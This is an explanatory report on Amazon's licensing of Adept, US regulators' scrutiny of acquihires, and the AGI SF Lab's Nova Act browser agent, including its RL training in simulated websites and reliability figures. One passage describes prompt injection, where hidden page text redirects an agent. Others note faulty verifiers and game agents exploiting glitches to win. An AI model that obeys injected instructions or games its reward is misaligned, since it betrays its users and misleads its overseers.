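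Amazon's defense that it had no interest in owning Adept is more convincing about Adept's business than about its technology. Prasad expected the license to speed up Amazon's own work on agents, and Amazon reportedly paid at least $330 million for it. Some of that money was probably meant to keep the staff's departure friendly, which would mean Amazon was paying for more than software and ordinary recruitment.

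The right to change jobs is a stronger point, since nobody could have forced Luan to stay at Adept. But employees could still have resigned if Amazon had been required to report the deal, though Amazon might have had to wait about a month to complete the package of hiring and licensing. The freedom to change jobs is therefore a good argument against banning such deals but a weak one against requiring companies to report them.

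The CMA might still have lacked the power to review the Adept deal. Adept had only a limited trial product and Amazon had no comparable agent on sale, so there was probably no UK service that both supplied with a combined share of 25%. The CMA has wide discretion in defining the service and might have chosen foundation models in general, but Amazon was a minor supplier of its own models in mid-2024. The CMA can no longer review the deal, because UK law normally allows only four months after a merger becomes public.

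### US policy since 2024

American officials had worried about deals like this for years. According to WilmerHale, Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, warned in 2021 that technology companies might be structuring deals to avoid notification. In January 2026 Ferguson said the FTC was beginning to examine whether companies had to report sufficiently large AI "acquihires", and whether some unreported ones had broken the rule against such avoidance.

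Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026) reports Ferguson's view that no single rule determines when hiring a team becomes a reportable acquisition. Ferguson said in a Bloomberg podcast, quoted in Proskauer's *FTC Focus*, that the FTC "wouldn't be setting acqui-hire rules generally". Case-by-case enforcement lets the agency look at the substance of each deal but gives a company in Amazon's position little guidance on whether to file.

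The FTC's top antitrust official went further in March, saying reverse acquihires appear designed solely to avoid reporting requirements (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). "Solely" seems too strong for Adept, because Amazon also had a commercial reason not to take on Adept's business, which it did not want.

Recent changes to the FTC's notification form did not make license-and-hire deals reportable. The FTC introduced a longer form in February 2025, but a federal court struck it down a year later and the agencies went back to the old one. The longer form changed what companies had to disclose but did "not change which acquisitions need to be reported", according to the FTC's *HSR Final Rule Supporting Statement* (2024).

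A change to which deals companies must report is under discussion. On March 25, 2026, the FTC and the Justice Department asked for public comments on the notification system, including on certain deal structures (Davis Polk, *Antitrust agencies request public comment*, 2026). Ferguson later said the request contained a series of questions on acquihires. Comments closed on May 26. The FTC (2026) said it was considering a new rulemaking process, but no new rule on license-and-hire deals is public.

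By June, Ferguson was telling MLex that the agency had become better at finding these deals before they closed. When it finds one in time, its staff can seek information and decide whether the arrangement resembles a merger. Once a deal closes, it is difficult to unwind. Unwinding the Adept deal would have been close to impossible, since no regulator could order the researchers to return, and some of the founders soon left Amazon too.

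Ferguson also argued that companies no longer needed such structures. He said he might block an illegal deal but would not hold up a legal one. He was alarmed that acquihires had grown from hiring a handful of engineers to deals worth billions of dollars. But he thought buyers in AI were more likely to want technology for their own products than to eliminate a competitor. This fits what is known of Amazon's motives, because Amazon put Adept's people to work on agents straight away.

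The largest case so far is Nvidia's $17 billion deal with the AI chip startup Groq, announced in December 2025. Nvidia took a non-exclusive license to Groq's technology and hired several executives, including the founder, Jonathan Ross. The price was about 50 times Adept's reported license fee. The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid antitrust scrutiny, according to a New York Times report summarized in Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026).

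The department opened the investigation shortly after the announcement and sent Nvidia a formal request for information, a more serious step than the FTC's informal questions to Amazon. The department could fine Nvidia but is unlikely to try to undo the deal. Nvidia's spokesperson called the Groq story an example of the American system rewarding entrepreneurs and promoting innovation. According to 许's *规避反垄断审查？*, a Chinese account of the same report, the investigation had reached no conclusion as of September 2026, and the department might still find that Nvidia did nothing wrong.

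## The lab's mandate, December 2024

Luan's work at Amazon continued despite the FTC's questions. The June 2024 deal had given him a team, AGI Autonomy, but Amazon announced the AGI SF Lab only on December 9, 2024, according to TechCrunch's *Amazon forms a new AI agent-focused lab led by Adept co-founder* (2024). The Robot Report's *Amazon opens AI lab in San Francisco* (2024) notes that Amazon had introduced Nova, its family of in-house foundation models, the week before. Amazon had also just doubled its investment in Anthropic to $8 billion.

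Luan, the lab's head, wrote the post announcing it with Pieter Abbeel, the roboticist who came to Amazon through the Covariant deal. Abbeel had a job in Amazon's robotics division and was to work closely with Luan. According to Amazon, the lab would first develop "new foundational capabilities" for useful agents that can act in the digital and physical worlds. The phrase presumably meant general abilities that many products could use.

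### What the lab planned to research

The people from Adept had built agents that used ordinary tools such as web browsers and code interpreters. A digital agent might download a month's sales figures, write a few lines of code to total them and paste the result into a report. A physical agent might be a robot that fetches an item from a warehouse shelf.

Luan later gave an example that combines the two, in an interview with Heath titled *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*. If asked to find a molecule that binds to a certain receptor, a chatbot would summarize the research. An agent would run an experiment on the laboratory's own machines, use the result to choose the next one, and continue until it found the molecule.

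Luan and Abbeel also wanted agents to learn from human feedback. For example, if an agent files an invoice and an accountant moves the shipping charge to a different category, the agent should file the next shipping charge correctly. Luan had relied on this kind of learning at Adept. In March 2024 he said in Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3* that a person would take over tasks that were still too hard for the model, and the model could learn from how the person solved them.

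Agents would also have to correct themselves. An agent that has picked a flight in the wrong month should notice the mistake on the confirmation page and go back. Luan said in Unsupervised Learning's *David Luan* (2025) that models trained only to imitate people tend to go wrong in situations they have not seen before. He said that if an agent deleted a third of a customer's accounting entries one time in seven, the customer would never use it again.

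The post's last requirement was that agents "infer our goals". Luan told Unsupervised Learning that an agent should work out what the user meant. For example, someone who asks for a train to a 9 a.m. meeting wants to arrive before 9, even if they don't say so. The Robot Report instead took "our goals" to mean the lab's goals.

Luan and Abbeel were particularly excited about three lines of research. The first was combining large language models with reinforcement learning to improve reasoning and planning. A language model learns by predicting text. Training raises the sum of log *p* over the text, where *p* is the probability the model gives to each word that comes next. Reinforcement learning raises the expected value of a reward *R*, which depends on how a series of actions turns out. For an agent filing an expense claim, *R* could be 1 if the correct claim ends up in the system and 0 if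 it doesn't. To earn the reward, the agent might have to plan ahead, for instance by getting a manager's approval before submitting the claim.

Luan thought that neither text prediction nor reinforcement learning was enough alone. Training a model to predict text penalizes it for discovering anything new, because new knowledge is not in the training text. Reinforcement learning can lead to discoveries, but a model that starts from random behavior would take far too long to rediscover human language or learn how to file taxes. A language model has already learned about tax returns from text, so reinforcement learning can focus on training it to file one.

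Many tasks, such as writing a legal document, have no simple test of success. Luan argued that a model can supply the reward for these tasks, because models are better at judging work than at producing it. This works only to the extent that the model judges well, since the agent will also learn to repeat any bad work that the model scores highly.

The second line of research was learned world models. A world model takes the current state *s* and an action *a* and predicts the next state *s′*. A learned one is trained on data or experience, so programmers do not have to write the rules. An agent with a good world model could predict that a delete button will permanently remove a customer's record and look for an archive button instead.

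The third was to extend agents to physical environments. An agent that has learned on a screen to try another route when the first one fails might do the same when controlling a robot whose usual aisle is blocked. Luan told Unsupervised Learning that digital agents let researchers tackle some hard problems before they pay for real-world equipment. A wrong click in a test program also does almost no damage compared with what a robot could break by dropping a box.

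Adept had built software agents, not robots, though Luan had done robotics work. In March 2024 he was sure a foundation model for robots would work, but said he was "personally less excited" about it, because it seemed to him more about replacing workers than helping them. The robotics part of the mandate probably came more from Abbeel and Amazon's warehouses than from Adept.

### How the lab planned to work

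Luan and Abbeel promised to combine "the agility of a startup with the resources of Amazon". They said they would keep the team small to give each person as much computing power as possible.

Luan had seen Google give researchers credits to spend on chips. He told Latent Space that anyone there who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues not to run theirs. He believed OpenAI had beaten Google to GPT-3 because it concentrated its resources on a few big projects.

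His other argument for small teams was that a foundation model is a single product. In a program like Microsoft Word, one engineer can work on the save button while another works on cloud storage. When a team trains a model, a change to the training data can affect, often unpredictably, the reinforcement learning and the speed of the finished model, so everyone's work affects everyone else's. A team of ten has 45 pairs of people who may need to coordinate, while a team of a hundred has 4,950.

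Computing power was also one of Luan's main reasons for joining Amazon. He told Heath that each of the "four crucial remaining research problems" on the way to AGI would need a cluster of chips costing tens of billions of dollars. Even $10 billion is about 24 times what Adept raised in total. Luan and Abbeel did not publish the lab's computing budget, so it is hard to check how much computing power each researcher received.

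Each team in the lab would have the autonomy to move fast and a long-term commitment to "high-risk, high-payoff research". This was a change for Luan, who had told Latent Space nine months earlier that Adept was "not a research lab". At Adept he had argued that working for customers was a faster way to AGI, and the company had built tests for its models from tasks its customers wanted done.

He continued to serve customers at Amazon. In Amazon's transcript of a recruiting video, XJ Wang, who heads the lab's reinforcement learning group, says the team owned the model, the system, the product and the customer experience "end-to-end". Having to fix customers' problems quickly leaves a team less time for research that may take years to produce results.

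Luan and Abbeel planned to hire a few dozen people with any level of experience, including some from physics, mathematics and quantitative finance. Luan told Unsupervised Learning that the best way to build AI changes every couple of years, and that people too attached to the previous way can slow a team down. But he told Heath that there were probably fewer than 150 people in the world he would trust with a giant amount of computing power, and that newcomers should work alongside a few of them. The lab also employed Danielle Perszyk, a cognitive scientist profiled in Puck's *Amazon’s A.G.I. Prime* (2025).

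About 50 people had moved from Adept, a few of them to the hardware division, so a few dozen more would have brought the lab to perhaps 80 to 100. Prasad had reportedly brought about 8,000 people into the AGI organization, so the lab would have been about 1% of that organization's size.

### What the mandate left out

Luan and Abbeel wrote that the lab would build on the work of Amazon's broader AGI team, which had just introduced Nova. Prasad oversaw Nova's development, according to *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* (Goldman, 2025). Luan and Abbeel did not make the lab responsible for Amazon's main base model, the general-purpose model that the company adapts for different uses. Amazon's recruitment page for the AGI organization also lists frontier models and the abilities of agents as separate kinds of work.

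The lab therefore depended on a model that other people were building. If Nova was weak, Luan's team could try to compensate with better training for agents, but it could not decide how Amazon built the next Nova, although it had some influence. In August 2025 Luan told Heath that the lab ran "pretty independently" but had contributed much of its own technology to Nova.

Heath suggested in the same interview that Nova was not in the same class as Claude, GPT-5 or Gemini. Luan replied that a newcomer should bet on the next change in how companies train models, because established companies have less of an advantage when the method changes. He thought Google had caught up this way with models designed from the start for images as well as text, and DeepSeek had done so with models that reason. If Amazon was first to work out how to train agents, he said, "it basically brings us to the frontier".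 This was a much bigger role than the founding post had given the lab.

Luan also had a commercial argument. Amazon's cloud customers rent servers and storage, and he expected agents to become the basic thing they would pay for. But the founding post did not name a product, a deadline or a performance target for the lab.

It did not define AGI either, and used the letters only in names. Some journalists still took the name as a description of the goal. Puck wrote that the lab was "still chasing the dream" of AGI after others had abandoned it. *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report* (Millward, 2026) described the whole AGI organization as a division for a theoretical AI that understands and learns "just like a human". The Decoder's *Amazon opens new AI agent research lab in San Francisco* is closer to what Luan and Abbeel wrote. Puck had some basis for its description because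 Luan often said he was working towards AGI, but he meant something more specific than human-like thought.

### Luan's view of AGI

In March 2024 Luan told Latent Space that he preferred essentially Adept's definition of AGI, a model that can do anything a human can do on a computer. In February 2025 he limited this to anything useful a human can do on a computer, and added a second definition, a model that can learn such a task as fast as a human generalist. By August he was describing a model that could *help* a person do anything they want on a computer, which he called the first important milestone. This goal is easier to achieve because the person can still do part of the work.

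Luan disliked OpenAI's older definition of AGI, a system that outperforms humans at economically valuable tasks, because it implied replacing people. When Heath mentioned that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, now thought of AGI as a model that can improve itself, Luan asked "to what end".

Researchers disagree on what general intelligence is and on whether anyone can measure it in a machine. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, thinks AI researchers are often overconfident about this. Luan's definition partly avoids the problem, because anyone can list computer tasks and check which ones a model can do. His definition leaves out the physical world, so the lab's robotics research went beyond what he counted as AGI.

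Luan's definition of AGI includes agents almost automatically, but he also made a more substantial argument for them, based on how models learn. A model trained on text learns which words tend to follow others, but not what happens when it acts. He borrowed a comparison from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, that nobody would learn tennis by spending 99% of their time watching videos of it. Agents can practice, and computers are convenient for this because researchers can simulate the programs people use. The lab later trained its agents in such simulations.

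Practice also produces new training data as useful internet text is running out. In *Computer Use*, the AI blogger yusu argues that agents that use computers are the most promising source of internet-scale data.

The host of Unsupervised Learning asked Luan about critics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who doubt that language models can think originally. Luan pointed to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that found new strategies in the board game Go, and to OpenAI programs that learned to finish video games faster by slipping through walls. These examples show that reinforcement learning can discover new ways to reach a goal, but AlphaGo was not a language model, and games have clearer goals than most office work.

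A more serious problem for Luan's view is that he may have reversed cause and effect. Better general models may produce good agents, in which case the company with the best base model will also have the best agents. In 2024, the hosts of Latent Space relayed a similar question, asking what was still special about Adept now that anyone could use a version of GPT-4 that understood images. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google AI Studio, goes further in Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*. He expects the software that developers build around models to be useful for only about 12 months, because the models will absorb its functions.

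Luan told Latent Space that base models were becoming a commodity and that the advantage would go to companies that designed the model, its controls and the product together. He later told Heath that chat models were converging but agents were not, because agents need a different kind of training.

This is a reasonable answer to Kilpatrick, whose argument is about the software around a model, not the model's training. It is less convincing against a competitor that gives its own general model the same training, because that competitor combines Luan's method with a stronger starting point. Luan had admitted in February 2025 that an early lead in AI rarely lasts and that the labs were "all trying relatively similar ideas". Even if he is right that practice on computer tasks leads to AGI, a separate lab for agents could still lose to a company that trains one model for everything.

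## What the lab built: Nova Act and its research, 2025 to 2026

The lab's first release came less than four months after Amazon announced the lab. On March 31, 2025, Amazon introduced Nova Act, a model that operates a web browser, as a research preview, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon introduces Nova Act* (2025). It came with a software development kit (SDK), a set of tools for building agents on the model. Luan told GeekWire that agents were "the last missing piece on the path to general intelligence" (*Amazon unveils Nova Act, moving further into the AI agent race*).

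Like Adept's ACT-2, Nova Act chooses its clicks and keystrokes from a picture of the screen. At a conference in December 2025, lab staff said they chose the browser because it was the closest thing to a universal set of controls in the digital world, according to a machine-made transcript in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*. An agent that can use a browser can reach an airline's booking page and a company's sales records with the same few actions.

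### From preview to cloud service

Nova Act moved from the lab's website to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). In July 2025 AWS (2025) opened a preview that worked with its systems for access control and storage. On December 2 it made Nova Act a full commercial service, priced per hour of agent work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon rolls out Nova Act for AI browser agents* (2025).

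The commercial version of Nova Act runs on a custom version of Nova 2 Lite, a fast, low-cost model in Amazon's Nova family, so the lab still relied on Amazon's general model.

Nova Act continued after the lab closed. When Amazon shut the San Francisco site in July 2026, GeekWire reported that the service was still available and that customers were using it. Nova Act is not on *Services in Sunset*, AWS's list of services it is retiring, which has entries up to September 29, 2026. eWEEK's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) names several Nova models that Amazon was scaling back, but not Nova Act.

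Nova Act's long-term future is less certain. AWS's *Amazon Nova Act User Guide* (2026) lists version 1.0, released in December 2025, as the stable model and version 1.1 as a preview. AWS promises to support each stable version for at least a year. If that year runs from the release date, the guarantee for version 1.0 expired on December 2, 2026.

### How a developer builds an agent

In its March 2025 post, Amazon wrote that agents working towards a broad goal still needed constant supervision. The best models completed only 30% to 60% of the tasks in many browser tests. The lab therefore had developers break a job into short commands that the model could carry out reliably, and connect the commands with ordinary code.

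Amazon found that commands to Nova Act worked best when the agent could finish them in fewer than 30 steps. The instructions in its *Nova Act SDK* advise developers to split larger tasks into separate commands. For example, a developer planning a trip shouldn't ask for a hotel, a rental car and a lunch reservation all at once. The developer should ask for the hotel first, have the agent return the hotel's address, and use that address in separate commands for the restaurant and the car. If the hotel command still fails, the developer can split it into searching, sorting by customer rating and booking the first suitable result.

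A simple program for filing an expense claim might look like this:

```
nova.act("open a new expense claim")
nova.act("enter 42.50 as the amount and March 3, 2026 as the date. do not submit")
result = nova.act_get("Is the amount 42.50 and the date March 3, 2026?",
                      schema=BOOL_SCHEMA)
if result.parsed_response:
    nova.act("submit the claim")
else:
    ask_a_person()
```

Each `act` line gives the model a command in plain English. The `act_get` line sends the model a question about the page and restricts the answer to yes or no so that the program can use it. The rest is ordinary Python, and `ask_a_person` is a placeholder for the developer's own code to alert a colleague.

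The second command, which fills in the form, takes several steps. AWS's *Amazon Nova Act* (2025), a technical summary of the service, describes the cycle:

1. The SDK takes a screenshot of the form and sends it to AWS with the command.
2. The model writes some brief reasoning (for instance, that the amount field is empty) and chooses an action, such as clicking on that field.
3. Safety software checks the proposed action. The SDK then carries it out through Playwright, a standard tool for controlling a browser from code.
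4. The SDK takes another screenshot. The model can now see whether the click worked, and chooses to type the amount.
5. The cycle continues with the date. If a calendar pops up and covers the form, it appears in the next screenshot and the model has to deal with it.
6. When the model judges that it has finished, the command ends and the developer's program moves on to the check.

The check in this example can miss errors because the same model fills in the form and answers the question about it. If the model misreads a blurry 42.50 as 47.50 once, it may misread it the same way again. A safer program would look up the saved claim in the company's database.

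Developers can also keep some actions away from the model. To enter a password, the agent clicks on the password field and Playwright types the text, so the developer doesn't have to put the password in a command. Amazon warns that the model will still receive any sensitive information visible in a later screenshot. For decisions that need judgment, the agent can ask a person to approve an action or to take over the browser.

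Agents that read web pages are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page to redirect the agent. AWS trained Nova Act to resist this but says it cannot guarantee that the model always will, and it recommends limiting an agent to approved websites. AWS also reports that Nova Act blocked 96.4% of harmful prompts in an internal test. Those prompts were requests for harmful actions, such as fraud, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model resists instructions hidden in a page.

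### Training in simulated websites

The lab first trained Nova Act on examples that people had annotated, and then used reinforcement learning. It did not let the agent practice on the live web during this second stage. *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL*, which the lab published in April 2026, explains that a half-trained agent clicks at random and might delete data or buy something expensive. It also notes that real websites change, so a sequence of clicks that worked yesterday might fail today.

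The lab built simulated websites, which it called gyms. Its staff said in December 2025 that they had made hundreds, including imitations of travel sites and customer databases. Jason Laster, the engineer who led this work, discussed it in a 2026 episode of the lab's podcast, Making Mind, titled *Building Reinforcement Learning (RL) Gyms to Shape Agent Learning with Jason Laster*. According to the episode's summary, realistic detail matters more than the number of simulations.

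Training starts with a task on one of these sites. The lab found that "buy a shirt" is too vague to be a good task. "Buy the cheapest blue cotton shirt available in size M" is better, because the agent has to search, filter, compare prices across several pages and check the size. The agent then attempts the task many times without being told which steps to take.

An automatic check, called a verifier, determines whether each attempt earns a reward. Amazon Science's *The unseen work of building reliable AI agents* gives the example of sending an e-mail. The verifier checks the simulated site's database and gives the reward only if there is exactly one new e-mail and the agent has not created, changed or deleted any unrelated record.

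The training software then updates the model. In the simplest textbook version of this method, it changes the model's parameters in the direction of the average of

(*R* − *b*) × ∇ log *π*

where *R* is the reward for an attempt (1 or 0), *b* is the average reward on that task, *π* is the probability that the model gave to the actions it took, and ∇ is the direction of change in the parameters that raises log *π* fastest. Actions in successful attempts become more likely, and actions in failed attempts become less likely.

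The difficulty of a task also matters, because if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, *R* equals *b* each time and the model learns nothing. With a success rate of *p*, the variance of the reward is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50%, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and about 0.01 at 99%. The lab tracked recent success rates and favored tasks in roughly the 30% to 70% range, a set that changes as the model improves.

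Long tasks caused further problems. An agent may take 40 correct steps and then fail because of one mistake, and a simple update would discourage all 40. The lab suggested giving partial credit for intermediate milestones where possible, and preventing long failed attempts from dominating the update just because they contain more text.

Another difficulty was that small numerical differences between the program that generated the attempts and the one that updated the model could add up. The standard correction multiplies each attempt's influence by the ratio of the probabilities that the two programs give to its actions. If the probabilities differ by 1% in the same direction at each of 200 steps, the ratio for the whole attempt is about 7.3 (1.01 to the power of 200), so a few attempts can have far too much influence. The lab described capping this ratio, which makes training more stable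 but slightly biased.

### What the simulations teach, and where they mislead

Simulated sites let agents practice handling details that often cause them to fail. A drop-down menu may show a new choice before the server has registered it. A calendar may move when the page changes size, or reload just as the agent clicks. The lab's simulations varied these details on purpose, and the agent earned its reward only if the correct date or choice reached the database.

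Practice also addresses Luan's complaint about models that only imitate people, because the model makes its own mistakes and earns a reward if it recovers.

Some of what the model learned carried over to new settings. Amazon was surprised that early versions of Nova Act could play simple web games without any training on games. The lab also found that extra training on mathematics and coding problems improved results on web tasks. In one example, a model with this training inferred that customer reviews were probably under a "Marketing" menu, while a model without it kept scrolling and stopped without finding them. The lab reported these gains as relative improvements on its internal tests, so they are hard to compare with other labs' results.

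The method's main danger is a faulty verifier, which can teach the model to leave tasks unfinished or to avoid a good solution. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a study of automatic checks on web agents, found that the rule-based checks in common benchmarks tend to undercount successes. The lab's database checks avoid some of the problems of word-for-word matching, but someone still has to specify every allowed change and might forget, for example, that a legitimate update also adds an entry to an activity log.

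The simulations can also be too simple. If a site has buttons that do nothing, the agent learns a single path and fails when a real page behaves differently. Too much training on a narrow set of tasks can weaken the model's general reasoning, so the lab recommended continuing to mix in other reasoning problems.

This training also fits poorly with the lab's aim of building agents that infer a user's goals. A verifier needs a precise definition of success, so the training tasks have to be precise too, but real requests are often vague. The training probably taught Nova Act to follow instructions much better than it taught the model to work out what someone had left unsaid. Consistent with this, Amazon tells developers to spell out every choice the agent should make.

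### Test scores

Amazon published three scores with the March 2025 preview. It ran the tests itself and compared Nova Act with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, and OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent (CUA).

| Test | Nova Act | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OpenAI CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot Web Text (finding and using text on a page) | 93.9% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| ScreenSpot Web Icon (finding and using icons and other visual elements) | 87.9% | 85.4% | 80.6% |
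| GroundUI Web (using various page elements) | 80.5% | 82.5% | 82.3% |

Nova Act was ahead on two tests and slightly behind on the third. This was a good result for a new team against two of the strongest AI companies, although Amazon used simple prompts and acknowledged that better ones might have raised its competitors' scores.

In all three tests, the model has to find or use one thing on a page, which is much easier than completing a whole task. TechCrunch's *Amazon unveils Nova Act* noted that Amazon had not used more common agent tests such as WebVoyager, which consists of whole tasks on real websites. Amazon also reported scores above 90% on its internal tests of date pickers, drop-down menus and pop-ups.

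With the December 2025 release, Amazon reported results on whole tasks. In *Building AI agents that actually work*, the lab said Nova Act did better than other models on WorkArena L1, a set of basic tasks in business software, and on two versions of the REAL benchmark. Lab staff said at the December conference that Nova Act had beaten models of similar size, such as Claude Haiku, and the much larger Claude Sonnet.

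Garg, Caples and colleagues built the 2025 benchmark *REAL* from copies of 11 popular websites and wrote 112 tasks for them. The best model they tested at the time completed 41% of the tasks. REAL is a much better test of an agent than ScreenSpot. However, the lab trained Nova Act in the same kind of environment, a simulated website with a fixed definition of success, so a high score may overstate how well the model works on live sites.

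These results are out of date. By the end of 2025, one agent system had passed the human score on OSWorld and AndroidWorld, which test whole tasks on desktop computers and phones. In late 2026, the strongest general models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and many tests that were hard in 2025 are largely solved. Nova Act's stable model dates from December 2025 and builds on a small base model, so it probably trails the leading systems on difficult tasks. It may still be good value for routine tasks, where speed and price matter more.

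### The arithmetic of reliability

As with Adept's workflows, small error rates compound over a long task. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and errors are independent and never corrected, the chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step task about 60% of the time.

| Steps in the task | Success at 95% per step | At 99% | At 99.5% | At 99.9% | Accuracy per step needed for 90% success |
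|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 98.95% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 90% | 98% | 99.47% |
| 30 | 21% | 74% | 86% | 97% | 99.65% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 78% | 95% | 99.79% |
| 93 | 1% | 39% | 63% | 91% | 99.89% |

The last row is a real case from Amazon's *Useful, reliable agents from prototype to production*, in which the lab described a single command that ran for 93 steps on a public benefits form. To finish such a form 90% of the time, the agent could make only about one uncorrected mistake in every 880 steps. Nova Act scored 93.9% on the easiest ScreenSpot test. If that rate applied to every step of a job, the agent would finish a 10-step job only 53% of the time.

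Agents can do better than this formula predicts because they notice and correct some of their mistakes. If an agent gets 99% of steps right and corrects half of its errors, its effective accuracy is 99.5%, and its success rate over 50 steps rises from 61% to 78%. This is why the lab emphasized recovery so heavily.

Splitting a job into short commands helps for a similar reason. Suppose a 30-step job is split into three parts of 10 steps, and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. Without any checks, it finishes the job 74% of the time. If the developer's code catches every failed part and retries it once, the success rate rises to about 97%. This works only for parts that are safe to repeat, such as a search. Repeating a payment may charge the customer twice.

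Amazon's main claim for Nova Act was its reliability. In July 2025 the lab said it had achieved "90%+ end-to-end reliability" on the workflows of early business customers, meaning that the agent completed at least 90% of whole workflows. For workflows of 20 to 30 steps, that implies an effective accuracy of about 99.5% or more per step. An accuracy of 90% per step would give a success rate of only 12% over 20 steps. Adept's earlier claim of more than 95% was less clear, because it could have referred to whole workflows or to single steps.

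Amazon did not say how many workflows the figure covered, how long they were or who decided whether a run had succeeded. Customers could also rewrite their commands until a workflow ran well, and they probably did not deploy workflows that never became reliable. In its December press release, Amazon (2025) limited the claim to workflows "built by early customers". AWS's *Build reliable AI agents for UI workflow automation with Amazon Nova Act* made the broader claim of "over 90% task reliability at scale". The evidence supports the narrower claim, but it does not suggest that a new customer would get 90% on the first attempt. In its technical summary, AWS advises customers to measure reliability on their own workflows.

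Agents with the same average score can also perform very differently. Ten workflows that each succeed 90% of the time have the same average as nine that always work and one that never does, but a business could use the nine and drop the tenth. AWS typically averages its test scores over five runs, but an agent with a 90% chance of success on each independent run succeeds on all five only 59% of the time.

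Whether 90% is good enough depends mostly on what happens in the other 10%. An agent that stops one time in ten and asks for help is much easier to accept than one that deletes accounting entries, as in Luan's example. Nova Act can stop and ask for help, because a command that runs out of steps or turns out to be impossible produces an error that the developer's code can catch. Amazon has not said how many failed runs ended with such an error and how many produced a wrong result that nobody noticed.

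### Customers

Most of what is known about customers' results comes from Amazon's announcements:

| Customer | Use of Nova Act | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Hertz (car rental) | Testing its reservation pages | Testing takes hours instead of weeks, and new software ships five times as fast |
| Amazon Leo (Amazon's satellite internet business) | Testing its website and apps | 200 automated test scenarios, saving 60 days of developers' time |
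| Tyler Technologies (software for governments) | Turning written test plans into automated tests | Hundreds of hours saved |
| 1Password (password manager) | Signing in to websites | One command works on hundreds of sites |
| Sola Systems (business automation) | Healthcare, logistics and other workflows | Hundreds of thousands of runs a month |
| Navan (business travel) | Filling in hotels' payment forms | One script works for several hotel brands |
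| Alvee Health, with Rackspace Technology | Registering people for public benefits | An expected 30% increase in successful registrations |

Three of these seven customers used Nova Act to test software. Testing is a good first use for an imperfect agent because the company controls the website and a failed run rarely harms anyone. At Amazon Leo, Nova Act works through each test once and records its steps. Later runs replay the recording three times faster and with no AI costs, and the agent works out the steps again only when the page changes.

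Sola's case is more demanding because its chief executive said errors were not acceptable in the processes it ran. At Amazon's general figure of 90% reliability, 100,000 runs a month would produce 10,000 failures, so Sola must either do much better than that or have a good way to catch and repair failures. Sola's volume of runs is probably the best public evidence that Nova Act was useful for more than demonstrations.

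Other results were less definite. Alvee's 30% figure was a forecast, as was its claim that it could handle up to ten times as many cases. Navan's director of software engineering described a prototype that was about to go into production. Another Navan executive, quoted in AWS's *Amazon Nova Act SDK (preview)* from the same month, said the tool was already reducing repetitive work. Katalon, a software-testing company, said Nova Act was consistently more accurate than the alternatives it had tried, but Amazon's announcement included no scores from that comparison.

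Nova Act may have reached the most people through Alexa+, the new version of Amazon's assistant. Alexa+ used it to complete tasks, such as finding a repair service, on websites not directly connected to Amazon's systems. Amazon said this use could scale to millions of people, but did not report how many web tasks Alexa+ had completed or how often they succeeded.

### Publications, world models and robots

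The lab shared its research mainly through blog posts. Amazon Science's *Amazon AGI Lab* (2026) lists ten posts from December 2025 to May 2026. Several are about reasoning in agents. An April 2026 post describes how models that reason carefully about a problem in text start guessing when they have to solve it by clicking through a website. Others cover the use of outside software tools, old business systems and the design of AI interfaces. The last, from May 27, less than two months before the closure, announced open-source tools for annotation and verification.

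The April post on training is the most useful of these for other researchers, because it explains which problems the lab ran into and how to reduce them, but it lacks the detail needed to repeat the experiments. There is little sign of formal papers on Nova Act, though some of the lab's staff may have published work that did not carry its name.

There is even less evidence of work on learned world models and robots. In July 2025 the lab listed "learned world models as simulators for agent tasks" among the problems it still hoped to solve, and mentioned extending Nova Act's actions to the physical world. None of the ten later posts mentions either subject in its title. Engineers built the simulated websites as working software, so those are not learned world models.

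The lab tried to hire people for this research. One undated Amazon job advertisement mentioned world modeling in "both virtual and physical environments". Another, also undated, mentioned world modeling but not physical environments, and described the goal as building "useful enterprise agents".

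## Reorganization, closure and a single model effort, December 2025 to December 2026

The lab released the commercial version of Nova Act on December 2, 2025. About two weeks later, Amazon changed the leadership of its AI research. Over the following year it closed the lab, reportedly stopped developing most of its Nova models, and released a large new model from a different team. Some news reports give these events in the wrong order, which makes the closure look more like a reaction to people leaving than it probably was.

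### New leaders, December 2025

On December 17, Jassy told employees in a memo, which Amazon published, that Prasad would leave at the end of the year. Jassy put Peter DeSantis in charge of a new organization that combined the company's largest AI models, its custom chips and its quantum computing research. The AGI organization, including Luan's lab, became part of it. DeSantis had been at Amazon for 27 years and had led EC2, the service that rents out computing power, when it launched in 2006.

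Abbeel took over Frontier Model Research, the team within the AGI organization that builds the base model, and continued to work with the robotics division. Jassy cited Abbeel's experience in generative AI and reinforcement learning. Abbeel, who had announced the AGI Lab with Luan a year earlier, now led development of the kind of model that Luan's lab depended on.

Jassy wanted DeSantis to work on "optimizing across models, chips, and cloud software and infrastructure". A company that designs both models and chips can give a chip enough fast memory for the model it will run, and can choose model sizes that suit the chip. This mainly makes a model faster and cheaper to run. It does much less to improve the model's capabilities, although a lab that can afford more training runs can also try more ideas.

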